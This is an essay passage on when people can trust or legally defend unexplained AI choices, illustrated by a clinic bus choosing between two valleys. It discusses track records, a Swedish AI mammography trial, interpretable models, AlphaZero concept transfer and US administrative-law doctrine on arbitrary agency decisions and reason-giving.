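Suppose the board surveys both valleys after each of 100 ordinary trips and finds that the agent chose the needier one 70 times. Choosing by coin flip would do at least that well in only about one in 25,000 such series. Suppose also that the agent is equally reliable whichever valley it names, and that tonight's trip is like those 100. If the agent names the north, the board can put the probability that the north is needier at about 0.7. The agent's output is then a first-order reason to go north, as a survey result would be, even though nobody knows what the output is based on.

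The board should compare the agent's record with that of a fixed guess as well as a coin. If the north was needier on 70 of those nights, an agent that always named the north would have the same record without any judgement.

The board can also test the agent without surveying both valleys. Each night it can draw lots for whether the bus follows the agent or a coin flip, then count the patients treated. If the bus treats 30 patients in the needier valley and 10 in the other, as before, an agent that is right 70% of the time would average 24 patients a night and the coin would average 20. After 100 nights of each, that gap would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Randomizing also guards against the pharmacy problem, as long as the board looks at the patient counts from the coin's nights as well as the agent's.

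A good record can go out of date, for example if a new hospital opens in the south valley. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep monitoring algorithms that replace human judgement, but they note that operators tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. The board would do better to schedule regular checks than to rely on a dispatcher to notice a change.

### What a trial can tell one patient

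Medical researchers build such records with randomized trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), published in The Lancet by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

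Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (its specificity), so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse, but did not show that it reduced these cancers.

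A health authority can act on these results without knowing what the system responds to in an image. An individual woman can learn much less from them. The figures imply that about 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer, and that screening with AI found about 6 of them and raised about 15 false alarms. So a woman with a positive result has roughly a 30% chance of having cancer, if she knows nothing else about her case. She can't learn from the trial whether she is one of the 30%, or what in her mammogram raised her score.

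It also can't show that AI helped her in particular. The 6.7-percentage-point difference is a net gain across the group, so the AI-supported readers may still have missed some cancers that two radiologists would have caught. Figures for smaller groups help a little. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, detection was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, but these are still averages. The woman needs further tests to learn about her own case.

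### Opaque but tested, or interpretable

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led them to harm patients. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models leads to avoidable deaths. They would allow each system to do only the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

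The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for building models that people can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. A simple example for the clinic would be a model that adds up a few points for age, road access and recent illness. In a 2020 talk, Rudin added that people who understand a model can find its mistakes, and so end up with a more accurate one.

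One of Rudin's examples is Glenn Rodriguez, who didn't get parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. High average accuracy would not have helped him, because a program can be accurate across thousands of defendants and still be given wrong data about one of them. If he had been able to read the formula, he could have recalculated the score himself.

The two sides also disagree about a well-known pneumonia model. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive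 care. The reply is fair, but a track record supports a decision only if the test measured what that decision depends on. Testing the network's predictions against hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions were right.

Much then depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose in a given case. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable methods, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five well-understood measurements and catches 75% of cases, and the other uses hundreds of variables in combinations nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. It first argues that such gaps often exist because developers haven't put enough work into the interpretable model. That may often be true, but if they have done the work and the gap remains, the opaque model would predict 100 more arrests in every 1,000, which is a strong reason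 to use it.

Interpretable models can also be harder to read than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that when people read an explanation off a simple model such as a decision tree, they may include many features that weren't needed for the result. A program can efficiently compute a shorter explanation, but then people depend on the program instead of reading the explanation from the model themselves. The county could first test a points score and the trained agent on the same past trips. If they do about equally well, it should use the points score, since the board can at least check the arithmetic.

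### Answers that anyone can check

Sometimes people need neither a track record nor an explanation because they can check the answer itself. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the company's model Claude Fable, as Monash Lens reports. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it scales volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one, so no two points can land in the same place. If *w* stands for 1 + *xy*, the counterexample sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

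1. *w*³*z* + *y*²*w*(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*xw*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, *w* is −1/2 and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

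The check does not depend on how Fable arrived at the map or on whether the model had ever been right before. Mathematicians found an explanation afterwards. Tao traces the map to the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. Tao still lacks a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the map but leave their coefficients as an open problem.

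Only some of the clinic agent's work is easier to check than to do. A program can check that a schedule respects the driver's hours and that the bus has enough fuel. But with only two valleys, checking that the northern one is needier would take the same survey as finding out in the first place.

### Teaching people what a machine knows

The nurses could state their cues once researchers asked about them in the right way. Researchers have tried something similar with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's internal activity represents many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

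They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for new ones in three steps:

1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and found a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every move.
2. They used positions that illustrated the concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves. They kept the concept only if this helped the earlier version with new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
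3. They discarded another 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could represent them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

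Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and studying AlphaZero's play may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule that out.

The researchers taught the concepts by example and gave them no labels, so even if the grandmasters did learn them, nobody put them into words. The researchers explain AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, where it provokes a small weakness in the opponent's pawns so that it can later sacrifice its queen, but they concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for that concept have in common. The study therefore suggests that people can learn a machine's tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. County dispatchers could try this by studying nights on which they disagreed with the agent and it turned out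 to be right. If they learned to predict its choices, researchers could then interview them as they did the nurses.

### What it costs to demand words

The board could also require the agent to reason in words before it chooses. In people, this can make judgement worse. In a 1990 experiment, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face were worse at recognising it than people who hadn't. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. It also occurs with some other things people perceive, but not with spoken statements, which are easy to put into words, or with logical problem solving.

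*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people do worse. It compared answers given directly with answers given after written reasoning. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Direct answer | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
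| Find the same person among similar faces | 64% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (one of three datasets) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judge the water level in a tilted glass | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments (clearest cases) | 80% correct | 87% correct |

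The vehicle task suggests how the harm happens. An obvious rule gave the right label for eight vehicles out of ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 rounds. When it was strongly instructed to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as it did when answering directly. So the model could use the better method while reasoning in words, but by default it tended to use a rule that was easy to state. If the clinic agent's judgement depends on many small exceptions, making it reason first could have the same effect.

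The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still sometimes do worse when they reason at length. *BrainBench* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that moderate reasoning worked best on tasks about what other people believe or intend, and that long deliberation was associated with failure. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned that an online document was inaccessible, and so never searched for it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research showing that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable.

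Reasoning can also weaken unwanted associations, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found for some social biases. The clinic's designers can test which effect is stronger by running the agent on the same past nights with and without written reasoning. If it chooses better without written reasoning, they can have it choose a valley first and explain afterwards. The explanation then can't make the choice worse, although the board would still have to check whether it is faithful.

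## Judging whether one unexplained choice was arbitrary

The county board may accept a good track record or a fair coin toss, but a patient who lost out may go to court, and judges usually ask for reasons. Suppose a federal health agency runs the mobile clinic and uses the AI agent to schedule it. A woman in the south valley gets worse on the night the bus goes north, and she sues. The agency admits that it had no reason to prefer the north. American lawyers have argued for years about how judges should treat such an admission, mostly in cases about wildlife and nuclear waste.

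### What State Farm requires

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts must set aside federal agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act doesn't define either word, and courts don't review every agency decision. In 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had let the Service decide how to spend the money. A judge might also decline to review one night's bus route, but suppose the patient gets her hearing.

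The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered car makers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting airbags in 60% of them. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department's safety agency decided that it could no longer predict much benefit and dropped the rule, and the insurer State Farm sued. Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that the agency had acted arbitrarily. It could have solved the problem of detachable belts by requiring airbags, which it still considered effective, but it dropped the rule without writing anything about that option.

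The State Farm case is still the usual statement of what an agency must show a court. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't offer better ones in court.

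The agency's defenders argued that substantial uncertainty about a rule's benefits was reason enough to drop it. White agreed that an agency may act on serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, but said it can't merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what evidence there is and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

The health agency could explain that the bus had to leave, that it had no survey, and that doing one would have kept the bus in the garage. But it couldn't connect any of these facts to its choice of the north, so on one reading of State Farm it would lose.

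That reading may not last. Pierce (2026) points out in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the Supreme Court still applies State Farm, and that in 2025 it unanimously relied on the related duty to explain a change of position. But Pierce thinks that judges who stick closely to the text of the Act could make a good case for overruling State Farm. In the last major ruling before Congress passed the Act, in 1935, the Court upheld an agency's order because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible reason the agency might have had. Pierce hopes the Court won't return to that standard.

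### Vermeule's argument

Vermeule, whose article first appeared in 2015, argues that courts can keep the duty to give reasons and still uphold a pick. He assumes that the agency is acting in good faith and has already gathered all the evidence worth its price. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agency sometimes has to decide. A statute may set a deadline, or any decision may be better than none.
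2. It may have no first-order reason to prefer any of the options that remain.
3. It still has a second-order reason, which is whatever made it necessary to decide.
4. If a court insists on a first-order reason, it will have to set aside whatever the agency does. The agency must then keep trying forever or make up a reason.
5. An agency that decides because it must has acted on a reason. Its decision is first-order arbitrary, but courts should not treat it as legally arbitrary.

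The last step is about how to read the Act, so decision theory can't settle it. The step is most convincing when a statute forces the agency to decide, because Congress is unlikely to order an agency to choose and also forbid every available choice. If the agency didn't have to act, a judge can demand a first-order reason, since an agency without one could have left things as they were.

Vermeule's main example is the Secretary of the Interior's decision not to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as a threatened species. Biologists used to estimate the lizard's numbers by counting droppings, but by the time of the lawsuit both sides accepted that this method was discredited. A newer method, marking lizards and counting how many turned up again, had not yet produced reliable figures. The secretary found that the lizards were still viable throughout their range. In 2009 an appeals court set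 the decision aside, ruling that the secretary could not treat a lack of evidence that the lizards were declining as evidence that they were persisting.

"In a guessing contest," Judge John Noonan wrote in dissent, "one might defer to the government umpire." Vermeule agrees, because the record would not have supported the opposite finding any better. He also notes that the challengers had to prove the decision was arbitrary, and nobody had the facts to do so.

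But the secretary reported a finding about the lizards without saying that he was guessing. Vermeule prefers to call it a choice, since nobody could have known the facts, but a finding is different from a choice. A biologist who reads that the population is viable has less reason to count it than one who reads that the secretary had to guess. The majority could have sent the decision back for that reason alone and asked the secretary to admit that he didn't know. The health agency would have made the same mistake if it had told the patient that the north was needier.

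### Three signs that reasons have run out

A judge usually knows less about the problem than the agency, so Vermeule offers three rough signs of a genuine case. He calls the first mirror-image reversibility, meaning that the opposite decision would fail on the same ground. The southern patient complains that the agency had no evidence that the north was needier. If the bus had gone south, a northern patient could have made the same complaint about the south. But if pharmacy orders had doubled in the south that week, the southern patient could complain that the agency ignored the increase, and the northern patient would have no matching complaint.

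Vermeule illustrates this with fixed indexed annuities, savings contracts whose returns depend on a stock index. The Securities and Exchange Commission had to decide whether they counted as annuities under federal securities law and consider how its decision would affect competition. It thought either decision would help competition, because firms would know which rules applied. In 2010 an appeals court objected that the opposite decision would also have settled the question. Vermeule replies that the same objection would have defeated that decision too, so the court's ruling only prolonged the uncertainty.

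He calls this a stylised version of the case. In the real one, the court also faulted the commission for making no finding about how much competition already existed under state law, which it could at least have looked into. A judge therefore has to run the mirror test on every reason the agency could have found, not only on the one it gave. For example, "the bus had to go somewhere" supports both valleys equally, even if a phone call would have shown where the patients were.

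Another sign is that experts disagree and more argument doesn't bring them closer. The Department of Energy wanted to open a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, such as the SARS virus, at a nuclear weapons research site in California. It estimated the risk with an army model of accidents and natural disasters. The opponents' experts said that this kind of model was wrong for terrorist attacks. In 2012 an appeals court ruled for the department, because an agency may rely on its own experts when qualified experts disagree.

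Vermeule adds an explanation that he admits the court didn't give. Terrorists could read the department's analysis. If it concluded that an attack was unlikely, they might think the guards were complacent and attack, or they might conclude that an attack would achieve little. The department's choice of model could therefore change the risk it was trying to measure, and nobody knew in which direction. Vermeule accepts that expert disagreement is only weak evidence of such a problem, since it can have other causes, such as each side in a lawsuit hiring its own experts.

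Finally, a court can ask the agency to state plainly that it has run out of reasons. The agency could lie, but it will appear before the same judges in other cases and would lose their trust if someone exposed the lie. Vermeule calls the statement a reputational bond. Of the three signs, this one seems the most useful because it also tells the public correctly what nobody knows.

### Whether the agency should have looked harder

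Vermeule doesn't want courts to excuse an agency that failed to look for information. The National Park Service decided to let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska without preparing a full environmental study, although its own records described cheap research that could have resolved much of the uncertainty. Vermeule thinks the court that overruled the decision in 2001 was right. He compares the Service to mushroom pickers who won't pay a penny for a map that shows where the mushrooms are. He rejects only the court's broader claim that an agency must do a full study whenever more data might resolve the uncertainty, because that is always possible.

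Vermeule is more critical of the court that kept Yellowstone's grizzly bears on the threatened list in 2011. Whitebark pines, an important food source for the bears, were dying, and researchers had documented that more bears die when the pines decline. The Fish and Wildlife Service answered that grizzlies adapt easily to other foods, that the pines had never been a dependable source, and that grizzlies elsewhere managed without them. The judges asked why the remaining uncertainty favoured delisting the bears now instead of studying them further. Without an explanation, they wrote, "we might as well be deferring to a coin flip". Vermeule objects that when nobody can tell what further study would be worth, any point at which an agency stops studying is arbitrary.

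The judges seem to be right here. They asked the Service to explain why it was acting before looking for more evidence, which White had said an agency should generally do. The Service could also have left the bears on the list in the meantime, whereas the bus has to go somewhere tonight. The evidence was also asymmetrical, with a documented link between dying pines and dying bears on one side and the bears' varied diet on the other. The Service had first-order reasons to weigh, so the case is a poor example of reasons running out.

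The Supreme Court has since moved towards Vermeule's view on how much agencies must investigate. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews as long as the agencies' choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. Rulings like the one on Glacier Bay may become rarer. But the decision was about the environmental review statute, so it would help the health agency only by analogy. The agency should still expect to lose if both valleys' pharmacies would have given their order numbers over the phone in five minutes.

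### Whether a court may insist on caution

A judge might accept that the agency had to pick but require it to pick cautiously. Vermeule finds no general basis for that requirement in either administrative law or decision theory.

Two Supreme Court cases support him. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed power plants on the assumption that permanently stored waste would release nothing into the environment. The Court upheld this and wrote that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Methow Valley* (1989), it upheld a White House council's decision to stop requiring worst-case analyses, which the council thought gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. *Baltimore Gas* is narrower than it sounds, because the Court noted that the commission's other assumptions were cautious and that the optimistic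 one partly offset them.

In 2023 a federal appeals court went further than Vermeule had. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to assess whether lobster fishing was likely to jeopardise the North Atlantic right whale, and it gave the whale the benefit of the doubt where there were gaps in the data. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Judge Ginsburg held that the Service was neither required nor allowed to do this. The judges thus decided how pessimistic the Service should be, a choice Vermeule would have left to the agency.

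They did so by reading the Endangered Species Act as calling for an empirical judgement about what is "likely". Vermeule has no objection in principle, since he accepts that Congress can tell an agency how cautious to be. But people disagree about what Congress wanted. According to *Turning Tides*, the ruling conflicts with statements that legislators made when they amended the Act in 1979.

Who settles such disagreements now matters more. When Vermeule wrote, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, and he assumed that this gave agencies their room to choose. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves how much discretion a statute gives, and Bolinder (2026) insists that they do so before they ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Vermeule's argument still applies within whatever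 discretion is left. If the health agency's statute requires it to serve "the area of greatest need", a judge may read that as requiring a finding about need, which the agency couldn't honestly make. The agency would have room to pick a route if the statute required service every night but left the route to the agency.

### Coin flips in court

American judges showed their hostility to coin flips most plainly in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), which concerned how the Board of Immigration Appeals decided which deportable residents could apply to stay. The board compared two parts of the statute, a comparison that had nothing to do with whether a resident deserved to stay. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if the board had narrowed eligibility by flipping a coin, "we would reverse the policy in an instant".

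Vermeule suggests reading this narrowly. The board had relevant facts about each person and used an irrelevant test instead, which is different from running out of relevant facts. He concedes that Kagan may have meant to condemn every coin flip by an agency. The sentence about the coin wasn't needed to decide the case, but a lower court could easily follow it.

In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who, among other misconduct, had tossed a coin to settle which parent a child would visit at Christmas. Parents who expect a judge to hear them have reason to feel cheated by a coin toss. Scholars who defend coin tosses in custody disputes propose them as a rule that everyone knows in advance. Similarly, the patient has less reason to feel cheated if the agency announced beforehand that it would draw lots whenever it couldn't tell the valleys apart.

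Tossing a coin is also harder to defend when an agency is changing an existing policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to prove its new policy better than the old one, but it must have good reasons for the new policy and believe it to be better. An agency that chose between the two by tossing a coin doesn't believe the new one is better. So if the health agency has published a timetable that sends the bus south on Fridays, it can't let the agent draw lots again and send the bus north. It would need a reason for the change, even if it had none for the original timetable.

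### Pretext

If courts accept "we had no reason to prefer either", officials may say it to hide a reason they are ashamed of. Vermeule replies that officials can lie about their motives in any kind of case, and that courts can catch them with their usual methods. Courts can require a written record, make the agency answer its critics, let lawyers question its experts, and check whether its conclusions fit its findings.

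The last of these doesn't work on a pick. If the facts support both valleys equally, they are as consistent with a decision made to please a board member's mother as with an honest guess. This gives courts a reason to prefer a random draw, even though they dislike it, because an agency can prove that a draw was fair but can't prove that an official's whim was innocent.

An agency can also lose in court for inventing a reason. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the next census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his term and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence before him would have allowed him to add the question, but it sent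 the decision back to the agency because the reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

In the terms used for AI models, the secretary had an adequate justifying reason, but it wasn't the operative one. The courts learned this only because they had an unusually full record of what went on inside the department. Normally judges don't question officials about how they reached a decision.

### Thin review and provisional decisions

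*Rationally Arbitrary Decisions* is about picking, but Vermeule later widened the argument. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) propose that a court should set aside an agency's decision only if the agency had no reason for it at all, not even a second-order one. An agency could settle for a policy that is good enough without comparing it to every alternative, or act quickly on poor evidence because delay would cause deaths.

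They think the Supreme Court already works more or less like this. From its 1982 term to 2014, it decided 64 cases on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and agencies won between 87% and 92% of them, depending on how three mixed rulings are counted. These figures may overstate how well agencies do, since the government's lawyers choose which defeats to appeal. In the lower courts, agencies win about 70% of the time. A high win rate also doesn't show that judges accept choices made without a reason. Vermeule observed that agencies never use lotteries to decide, so none of these wins can have gone to an agency that admitted to tossing a coin.

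Gersen and Vermeule also distinguish having reasons from giving them. An official who has dealt with car companies for decades may be able to tell when an executive is bluffing about what a safety rule would cost, but may not be able to prove it to a judge. If the court demands an explanation, the agency will offer one that is easier to state but less true. They admit that an agency with no reasons could falsely claim to have reasons it can't explain. They suggest that judges should be more willing to believe this claim when the question depends on long experience of particular people and places than when it depends on statistics. An agency that makes the claim too often should expect growing suspicion.

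Even a thin explanation can be worth demanding. An official who knows she will have to explain her choice may think harder beforehand, and legislators can use her explanation to decide whether the agency needs money for a survey. Pierce adds that American policy now tends to swing from one side to the other with each new president, and that requiring reasons and evidence for a change slows this down. A second-order explanation serves some of these purposes. If the health agency writes that it sent the bus north by lot because it had no survey, Congress can consider funding one.

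Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, think Vermeule misdescribes the problem by imagining a lone official who must make a final decision on poor evidence. In their view, uncertainty usually builds up gradually, and a competent agency responds by making a provisional decision, monitoring the results and revising it. For example, regulators can require firms to report a product's side effects, or tighten a pollution limit as they learn what is dangerous and what it costs to control. Judges can review this process by asking their usual questions, such as whether the agency considered competing views and gave people a way to object. They can also ask why the agency knew so little. Kessler and Sabel argue that many cases in which no further reasons seem available, including several of Vermeule's, began with an agency that collected information badly.

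Vermeule had partly anticipated this. Some scholars had proposed that agencies adopt experimental rules to learn from them, and he asked which rule the agency should try first. In the bus example, somebody still has to choose where the bus goes on the first night. Some decisions also can't be provisional. A species, for instance, may die out before anyone revises the rule. Kessler and Sabel accept that some decisions are urgent and irreversible. They also discuss evidence that agencies can use provisional guidance to avoid the procedures for making proper rules.

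The two views are more compatible than either side suggests. Vermeule has a good answer for the patient who sues over the first night, and Kessler and Sabel have one for a patient who sues a year later, if the agency has kept drawing lots without ever recording how many people were waiting in each valley. The second patient's complaint is about the missing records, which the agency could have kept however the draws came out.

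### When AI drafts the decision

American agencies have started to use AI to help make and remove rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and aimed to eliminate roughly half. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that its chief lawyer had told staff "we want good enough".

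Gersen and Vermeule would let an agency settle for a good enough policy, but under State Farm a court can still set that policy aside if the agency gives a false account of the evidence. For example, a court can set aside even a sensible rule if a model writes that the rule has no effect on small firms and the agency's own files show otherwise.

Under State Farm, courts also consider only the reasons an agency gave at the time. If the health agency waits until the lawsuit begins to ask its agent why the bus went north, even an accurate answer will come too late. The agency needs a record from that night of what information the agent had, how it checked that nothing favoured either valley, and how it chose.

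AI makes it faster both to look for reasons and to make them up. When a model can read ten thousand public comments or old dispatch logs overnight, an agency will find it harder to argue that looking further would have taken too long, so more cases will resemble Glacier Bay. But an official who wanted to disguise a guess used to need days of staff work to write a convincing justification, and now needs a few minutes. Vermeule warned that courts that demand reasons where there are none will get invented ones. Language models will make those invented reasons better written, and an agency may not even know that they are invented.

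His three signs need some adjustment. A language model can write a persuasive case for either valley, so the fact that it has done so tells a judge nothing about whether the reasons were balanced. An official can run the mirror test on the draft instead:

1. Cross out every sentence that would support the opposite decision equally well, such as "patients need care tonight".
2. Check each remaining claim against the evidence the agency had at the time, and cross out those it didn't support.
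3. If anything is left, ask whether it really favours the chosen option, and whether the draft left out anything on the other side.

If nothing is left after the second step and a search for omitted evidence also finds nothing, the agency should admit that it is picking.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret when the experts are AI models. Ten runs of one model may disagree because of random sampling or agree because they share a bias, so neither result shows what ten independent specialists would have thought. A model also risks nothing by writing that it has run out of reasons. It could write the same sentence if it had never looked for reasons, or if the order of the options had determined its choice.

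### Whether an AI agent earns deference

Vermeule wants courts to defer to agencies because of qualities that agencies have, and an AI agent has few of them. Congress gave the decision to an official, so the agent has no legal authority. That need not rule out using the agent, since officials have always relied on staff and instruments. An official who must send the bus somewhere can adopt the agent's pick, and she has the same second-order reason for it as if she had tossed the coin herself. But she has to know that it is a pick. If she signs a draft that claims the north is needier, and believes it, no one with the authority to guess has decided to guess.

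An AI agent's strongest claim is to expertise. Courts let agencies rely on their own qualified experts, and a good track record is something like a qualification. But an agency that cites the agent's record to justify an ordinary trip is giving a first-order reason, so it doesn't need Vermeule's argument. That argument is for cases beyond anyone's experience, where the agency needs an expert who can recognise that the evidence has run out. A record of finding the needier valley on ordinary nights doesn't show that the agent can do that.

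The agent can't be held to account as an agency can. Vermeule is willing to let agencies choose how bold to be partly because voters and elected officials can judge the results over time. Congress can summon the head of the health agency, and the president can usually dismiss her. Neither has a comparable way to hold a scheduling program to account, and switching it off wouldn't deter the next one. People can hold the official responsible for the agent's picks, but that works only if she had a real chance to review them or at least approved the method.

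The agent also has no reputation to protect in court. An agency that falsely claims to have run out of reasons risks its standing with judges it will meet again. The agent's supplier may replace the model before the next case, so the judge can't assume she is dealing with the same system. The agency can put its own reputation behind the agent's claim instead, which is safer if it can show the judge a log that the agent couldn't alter.

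So a court has grounds to defer to the health agency, but not to the agent. The patient should lose if the agency can show that the bus had to leave, that nobody could have learned more in time, and that it had approved a lottery for such nights and recorded the draw. A judge who takes Kagan's sentence literally might disagree. But the agency should lose if it told the court that the bus went north because more elderly people live there, and the log shows that the agent chose whichever valley came first in its list, even though the agency could lawfully have sent the bus north by lottery.

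## Deciding what an AI agent must explain

Most of the clinic agent's choices will never reach a judge, but patients, dispatchers and board members will still ask about them. The county should decide in advance which choices the agent has to explain and what each explanation must contain. Both depend on what people want to do with the explanation.

### What explanations are for

A patient who lost out may want to contest the decision or learn how to get a different one next time. The county's engineers want to find mistakes, and the board wants to know whom to hold responsible. A list of the model's inputs might help an engineer but not the patient.

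When an agent has picked an option without a reason to prefer it, the agent can honestly explain only why it picked that way. For example, an agent that sent a bus to one of two valleys could say that the bus had to leave, nobody could tell which valley needed it more, and so it drew lots. This second-order explanation is still quite useful to people.

| Purpose | What people can do with a second-order explanation | What they can't do |
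|---|---|---|
| Contesting the choice | Dispute that the bus had to leave, that nobody could have learned more, or that the draw was fair | Show that the agent misjudged the south, since it made no judgement about it |
| Planning | Report cases of need before the next trip, since better information could prevent another draw | Predict which valley will win the next draw |
| Finding errors | Look for a missing survey or a wrongly excluded option | Find a mistake in how the agent weighed the two valleys |
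| Holding someone responsible | Ask who approved the draw and who left the survey undone | Blame someone for preferring the north |

Stating a reason also commits the person who gives it. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the county says it sent the bus north because more people over seventy live there, residents can expect it to send the bus to the older valley on other nights too, unless it can point to a difference. Schauer noted that legal institutions often avoid such commitments. Juries return verdicts without reasons, and the US Supreme Court usually turns appeals away without explanation. Katz and Zamir (2025) also observe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without reasons.

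A second-order explanation is also general, but it commits the county to a method rather than a valley, so it gives no one a reason to expect the bus in the north. If the county drew lots on Friday because it couldn't tell the valleys apart, it should draw lots again the next time it can't tell, unless it adopts a better method.

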